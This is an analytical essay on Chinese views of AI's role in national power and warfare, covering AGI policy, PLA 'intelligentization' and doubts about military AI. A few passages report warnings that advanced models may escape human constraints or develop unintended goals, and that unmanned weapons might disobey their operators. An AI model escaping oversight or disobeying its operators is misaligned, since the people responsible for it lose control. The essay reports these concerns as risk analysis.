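The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known argument against the view that an early lead in a technology matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that spreading a general-purpose technology through a country's whole economy does more to change the balance of power than inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it. Spreading it takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely, even though Germany led in the science-heavy chemical industry.

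Like Ding, Gao calls AI a general-purpose technology, but he puts more stress on being first. The CASS index fits Ding's view better, because a technology can raise a country's total most by strengthening the other components. Cai similarly writes, without using an index, that power now depends on who can turn computing power, data and algorithms into industrial advantage fastest and most effectively.

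Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gives another reason to doubt the value of being first. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape"), published in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu wrote that leading developers now update their models every few weeks instead of every few months. Chinese companies, Yu added, can often catch up on key technologies, or even overtake, within one or two of these cycles. If Yu is right, a technical lead may not last long enough to be worth much by itself. Yu still called AI development essential for winning the strategic initiative and achieving rejuvenation.

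The stated aims of "AI Plus" are consistent with most of Ding's argument, and the 2017 plan had already moved in this direction by setting targets for related industries. It is less clear whether the policy works. According to 环球网, China had built more than 35,000 "basic" smart factories by the end of 2025, over 7,000 "advanced" ones and over 230 "excellent" ones. The steep drop between the levels suggests that most of this adoption is still shallow. The figures also do not show how much more these factories produce.

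Chips are a problem for this strategy as well. Cai cites a US Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14 per cent. Companies need computing power to run AI as well as to develop it, so a shortage would slow its spread too. Yu is more optimistic, partly because the cost of running mainstream models has fallen by 99 per cent in three years. Yu also expects that factories using AI will generate data that improves the models, in which case spreading AI would help China develop it.

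### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

Observers disagree about whether the Chinese government is also racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in DigiChina's forum, thinks the government believes it can win the competition with the United States through AI adoption. Loke argues that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the government worked on market reforms and wider access to computing power and data, rather than putting its main resources into a few companies chosen to build AGI.

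The experts Chinese leaders invited also fit this reading. Toner pointed out that Zheng Nanning, the lecturer at the 2025 session, comes from an older tradition of computer vision research. Tan told legislators in 2018 that general AI was still in its starting phase. He called human-level machine intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" but said unrealistic targets had caused several of the field's past slumps.

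Johnson disagrees, arguing that AGI and the spread of AI through the economy are two pillars of one strategy, and that AGI has moved from a distant hope to an explicit goal. His best evidence is official backing for AGI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

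Some of Johnson's other evidence is weaker. He writes that the 2017 plan defined new-generation AI to include general AI, but the phrase he quotes comes from a list of research topics, where it is the last item under the first of eight headings. The plan's call for systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level supports his case better. Johnson also treats the agents and large models in "AI Plus" as "applied AGI", a standard by which almost any advanced AI policy is an AGI policy. He quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling AGI a certainty, but this is evidence of a company's aims rather than the state's.

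Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute takes a position between Loke's and Johnson's that fits the evidence better. She thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Central policy most clearly prioritizes applications, while cities, laboratories and companies pursue general AI with official approval. Their effort is serious, but the central documents do not show a race in which everything depends on reaching AGI first.

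Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute offers a reason this could change. He believes Chinese leaders increasingly think the United States wants to reach AGI first, gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over China and use it. He thinks they probably see falling behind as an existential threat. If he is right, they may come to treat AI as decisive because they think the United States does.

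### Danger and restraint

By 2026 official writing on AI included more about its dangers. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI offered huge opportunities but also posed challenges for governance. He proposed open cooperation on innovation, stronger awareness of risk so that AI stays safe and controllable, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. He was speaking to an international audience, which may be why he presented AI more as a source of common prosperity and security than of Chinese strength.

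The November essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which *Qiushi* published under the name Qing Yuan, is much blunter. Qing Yuan writes that AI is profoundly reshaping the international balance of power and that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that these models could develop unintended goals, and even threaten human survival, in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement in AI. These possibilities were not mentioned, at least in public, at Xi's 2025 session.

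The essay does not mention CNP, but it is easy to connect the two. Yan Xuetong, whom Quam quotes, wrote in 2014 that changes in CNP are the first factor in changes to the international order. The danger Qing Yuan describes is harder to fit into this view, because a lead in AI would not simply add to a country's power if the country could lose control of its own AI. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone and that AI must always remain under human control, and also criticises export controls and exclusive groups of countries.

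Cai gives a fuller account of how AI can both sharpen rivalry and restrain it. He starts from the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. AI worsens this tendency by strengthening armies, economies and governments, and by giving the two powers more to fight over, from chips to technical standards and public opinion. But AI also ties them together, because no country can build the whole supply chain of chips, equipment and software alone, both sides face the same risks from AI, and their researchers work in overlapping communities. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition".

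The claim that trade restrains the two countries looks like the least secure part of this argument. Cai also cites the theory of "weaponised interdependence", in which a country that controls a key point in a network can use it against others, and describes how the United States has done this with chips. China has responded by making its own chips, and Huawei has developed its Ascend processors for this purpose. The more this policy succeeds, the less the two countries will need each other, and the more Cai's case will rest on shared risks and contact between researchers.

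## What do Chinese military writers expect AI to change?

PLA writers expect AI to speed up fighting, from finding a target to choosing a weapon, and to give unmanned machines a much larger role in it. Many hope it will let China overtake the American military. PLA writers disagree about whether AI will change what wins wars, and many doubt that the PLA has the data, equipment or experience to use it well.

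### CNP as a forecast of victory

In the 1990s some PLA authors treated CNP as a way to predict the outcomes of wars. Li Qingshan, a colonel who wrote a book on high-technology warfare, thought that by comparing the two sides' CNP, people could "frequently know the results in advance", in Pillsbury's translation. Another colonel, Chai Yuqiu, described a similar but much older calculation. In 334 BC the strategist Su Qin persuaded six states to unite against the state of Qin, because together they had five times its land and ten times its military power. The example counts against the method, since Qin broke up the alliance in the following century and went on to conquer all six.

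Li allowed for such results. He wrote that CNP changes during a war, that bad strategy or weak decision-making can outweigh material strength, and that public opposition can reduce it. This makes the theory more realistic but hard to disprove, because an analyst can always blame a stronger side's defeat on its leaders or its public.

Li also thought that high-technology weapons could change "the appearance of warfare" but not its "laws of victory". Technology was one factor among several, and armies with worse weapons had often won.

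Writers on AI have not settled whether Li was right. In the PLA Daily article *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote that AI is bound to reshape the "logic of winning" (制胜逻辑), which seems to contradict Li directly, but also called advanced devices mere "technological ornaments" if data cannot flow between them and units lack skilled people. *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in the same newspaper, is closer to Li. It points out that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, not by technology alone.

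Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more powerful form of AI, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025). Hu, who held the rank of major general, led the design of the first big wargaming system that the PLA ran on computers. They expected AGI to disrupt ideas about war far more than earlier military revolutions had, but held that the essence of war, forcing an enemy to submit, would remain.

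Rong and Hu took a more cautious view of calculation than Li. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better estimates might make war rarer. Rong and Hu doubted that AGI would have this effect, because not all wars start this way and AGI would bring uncertainties of its own. They added that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident and more willing to gamble.

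### From mechanization to intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages, each building on the one before, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects them through digital data and networks. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the large volume of data that results, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

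The third term entered official texts gradually:

| Year | Text or speech | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress | Call to speed up military intelligentization |
| 2019 | Defence white paper | Growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare |
| 2020 | *Science of Military Strategy* | Intelligentized warfare as the main form of future conflict |
| 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | "Integrated development" of all three stages |
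| 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress | Three mentions of intelligentization |
| 2026 | Xi's speech to the Politburo in July | Call to "gradually build an intelligent military system" |

Sources disagree about when the concept of military intelligentization (军事智能化) first appeared. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) states that it was absent from the 2017 congress. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) dates it to Xi's speech there. Bresnick is right, because the Chinese text of the speech calls for faster military intelligentization.

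These texts give a general direction but few details. Bassler and Noon (2021) reported in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA still had no official definition of the term. Three years later, Bresnick found that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and thought the vagueness was deliberate. In his 2026 speech, Xi also called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" without saying how the military should use them in combat (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

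The *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the National Defense University, is closer to doctrine and carries more weight than a newspaper essay, but it does not order units to fight in a particular way. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn". Some works by individual authors also have semi-official standing, such as a report by Chai Shan, who called intelligentized air combat inevitable. The US Air Force think tank that translated the report saw in it "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", according to The Washington Times (2026).

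### How an intelligentized war would work

Newspaper essays give a much fuller picture than the official texts. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common use they discussed was decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), influence on people's thinking (14) and awareness of the battlefield (10). These counts are a good guide to what the Party's main military newspaper chose to print, but they don't show what the PLA was buying.

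The process starts with sensing. Commanders used to have too little information, but satellites, drones and radar now give them too much. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized war"), expect AI to filter out the noise, rank what is left and keep the commander's picture of the battlefield up to date. It might even detect an enemy commander's personal habits in intercepted communications. Zhang and Meng want people to make qualitative judgements and machines to do the quantitative work.

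AI would then help commanders decide faster. Zhang and Meng think the best plan may change from moment to moment in such a war, so a commander should not spend time looking for it. AI would list the options with their chances of success and their drawbacks, and the commander would choose one that is good enough. Two air defence brigade officers quoted by Wang and colleagues proposed an "order dispatch" system. Headquarters would publish a list of targets in real time, and software would compare the available weapons and assign one to each target, much as a ride-hailing app assigns a driver.

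Some authors go further. Takagi describes a forecast with three phases. In the first, commanders ask a language model about similar past wars. In the second, the model drafts whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI dominates decisions from planning through combat. PLA Daily writers supported this forecast by citing AI's high scores on the American bar exam and other tests. Those scores are weak evidence of how well AI would command, because an exam has known answers and no enemy trying to deceive the candidate.

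Unmanned forces would carry out many of the resulting attacks. Zeng Haiqing, a PLA major general, described cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft that divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences with their numbers. Other writers want unmanned craft to control the deep sea and strike ships from below, so that a weaker navy could challenge a stronger one.

The last part of the scheme targets the enemy's mind, which PLA writers call the "cognitive domain". They propose using AI to study what people read, buy and fear, then sending them disinformation or faked videos tailored to those habits and fears. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, expects this kind of warfare to be the basis of advanced combat power, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

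### Overtaking on the bend

Chinese strategists hope to skip ahead of a stronger opponent, which they call "leapfrog development". Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", a metaphor from racing.

This understandably appeals to a country that ranks itself second. If the form of war changes, some of the leader's advantages in ships, aircraft, bases and experience may count for less, whereas the challenger would otherwise have to match them over decades. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, found that Chinese analysts often describe the capabilities they need relative to American ones. They imply that China must be able to complete a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, faster than the United States can.

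PLA writers also say that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. Takagi compares this with Germany's defeat of France in 1940. France had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry, while Germany built a new way of fighting around them. The example supports the idea of a leap, but it also supports Li Qingshan, because the side with the worse tanks won. Takagi also cites the followers of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, who thought in the 1920s that bombers alone could win a war, though no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone.

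Leapfrogging is hard to reconcile with the PLA's own theory. If intelligentization depends on the weapons and data networks of the first two stages, China cannot skip those stages, and a country that has completed them has a head start. The five-year plan's call for "integrated development" avoids this problem by having the PLA work on all three stages at once. That approach is sensible, but it seems less like leapfrogging.

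Whether China can use AI to overtake the United States militarily also depends on who leads in the technology. Most of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick studied thought the United States led in military AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. InternetUA reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have also tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Relying on American technology can help China narrow the gap, but it is less likely to put China ahead.

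Zhang Xicheng used the image of overtaking on a bend as a warning, writing that an army half a beat slow in the new fields will hardly get another chance to overtake. On this view, the PLA has to move quickly even if there is no evidence that it can leap ahead.

### What PLA authors learned from Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 gave these writers a real case to study. That April, the PLA Daily called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and said the campaign was the first to use it throughout, from intelligence analysis to damage assessment, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The war is better evidence for the importance of AI than for leapfrogging, because the established power was the one using it.

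Researchers at the PLA's AMS drew more qualified lessons, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Kuang Lasheng argued that American AI could speed up targeting because human agents, technical surveillance and rehearsals had supplied it with data for years. Even a powerful algorithm, in Kuang's view, would be of little use with old or unreliable information. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei focused more on Iran, which had used cheap unmanned weapons to exhaust far more expensive interceptors. They recommended spreading out command posts so that a force could keep fighting after losing some of them.

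AI also gives an enemy new things to attack. A think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security noted that data centres become targets once armies depend on them for intelligence and precision strikes. The article's American author, Tye Graham, cautions that none of these writings proves that the PLA has changed its doctrine or purchases. Most of them confirmed what their authors believed before the war.

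### The doubts PLA authors raise

Bresnick's study is the most detailed account of Chinese doubts. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59 and defence industry researchers wrote 16, while most of the rest came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation. Articles selected this way cannot show how pessimistic the PLA is as a whole, but they made up 45 per cent of the 130, which is too many to dismiss as the work of a few dissenters.

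Data was one of these writers' main worries. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records still existed only on paper. Data from exercises may mislead an AI system because exercises are less intense than war, and even data from real battles is hard to label when the enemy is trying to deceive. Chinese writers suggest using simulated data or methods that learn from small samples. Simulations can produce more data, but their builders have to guess how an enemy will behave, which is what the PLA most needs to learn.

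Chinese military writers also worry about AI's reliability. An opponent can slightly alter an image or signal so that an AI system misreads it, and commanders may be unable to tell why a system made a recommendation. Some writers fear that officers will not trust AI, while others fear they will trust it too much. The PLA already worries about officers who cannot judge a situation, make their own decisions or handle surprises, which it counts among the "five incapables". Wang and colleagues think advanced AI could appeal to the PLA as a remedy. However, officers with poor judgement will also find it hard to notice when the AI is wrong.

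PLA writers have also discussed losing control of AI. In the articles Takagi read, they warned that unmanned weapons might disobey their operators or strike first by accident, and that fighting might move too fast for political leaders to stop it. Rong and Hu wrote that AGI will deter an enemy much less if commanders do not allow it to fire weapons, but that allowing it to do so hands life-and-death decisions to a machine. They also feared that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defence.

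Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI. Their choice of sources probably explains much of the difference, since many of their 16 journals cover technical subjects such as missiles, control theory and electronic warfare. Rong and Hu's essay appeared in the PLA Daily during the same period, so the subject had not disappeared. The RAND researchers suggest that the PLA may discuss it in secret or leave it to civilians.

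The Chinese writers Bresnick cites were writing before or just as ChatGPT appeared, and their claim that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation no longer holds. Better models do less to solve the shortage of combat data, the weak sensors and the poor links between units that they also described.

### What the PLA has fielded

The evidence that the Chinese military already uses AI is strongest for logistics and training. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and simulations. They found only concepts for using it to speed up combat decisions or help unmanned weapons cooperate. Secrecy may explain part of this difference, because a military has less reason to hide a warehouse system than a weapon.

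In 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to build and run its networks, and in September 2025 it displayed unmanned units at a parade in Beijing. Before the parade, the *People's Daily* promoted the event's "intelligentization" under three headings, but two of these were simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for tracking equipment. State television reported in January 2026 that one operator at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up tasks. The demonstration goes beyond theory, though flying in formation is much easier than coordinating an attack while an enemy jams the signals.

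The PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades, and its lack of combat experience limits all of this. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around that lack, an approach that may hide weaknesses in training and campaign planning. But the systems meant to make up for missing experience need data that the PLA could best get from combat. Zhang Xicheng calls for harder and more realistic training, and warns that without it even the best systems will stay in laboratories and on display stands.
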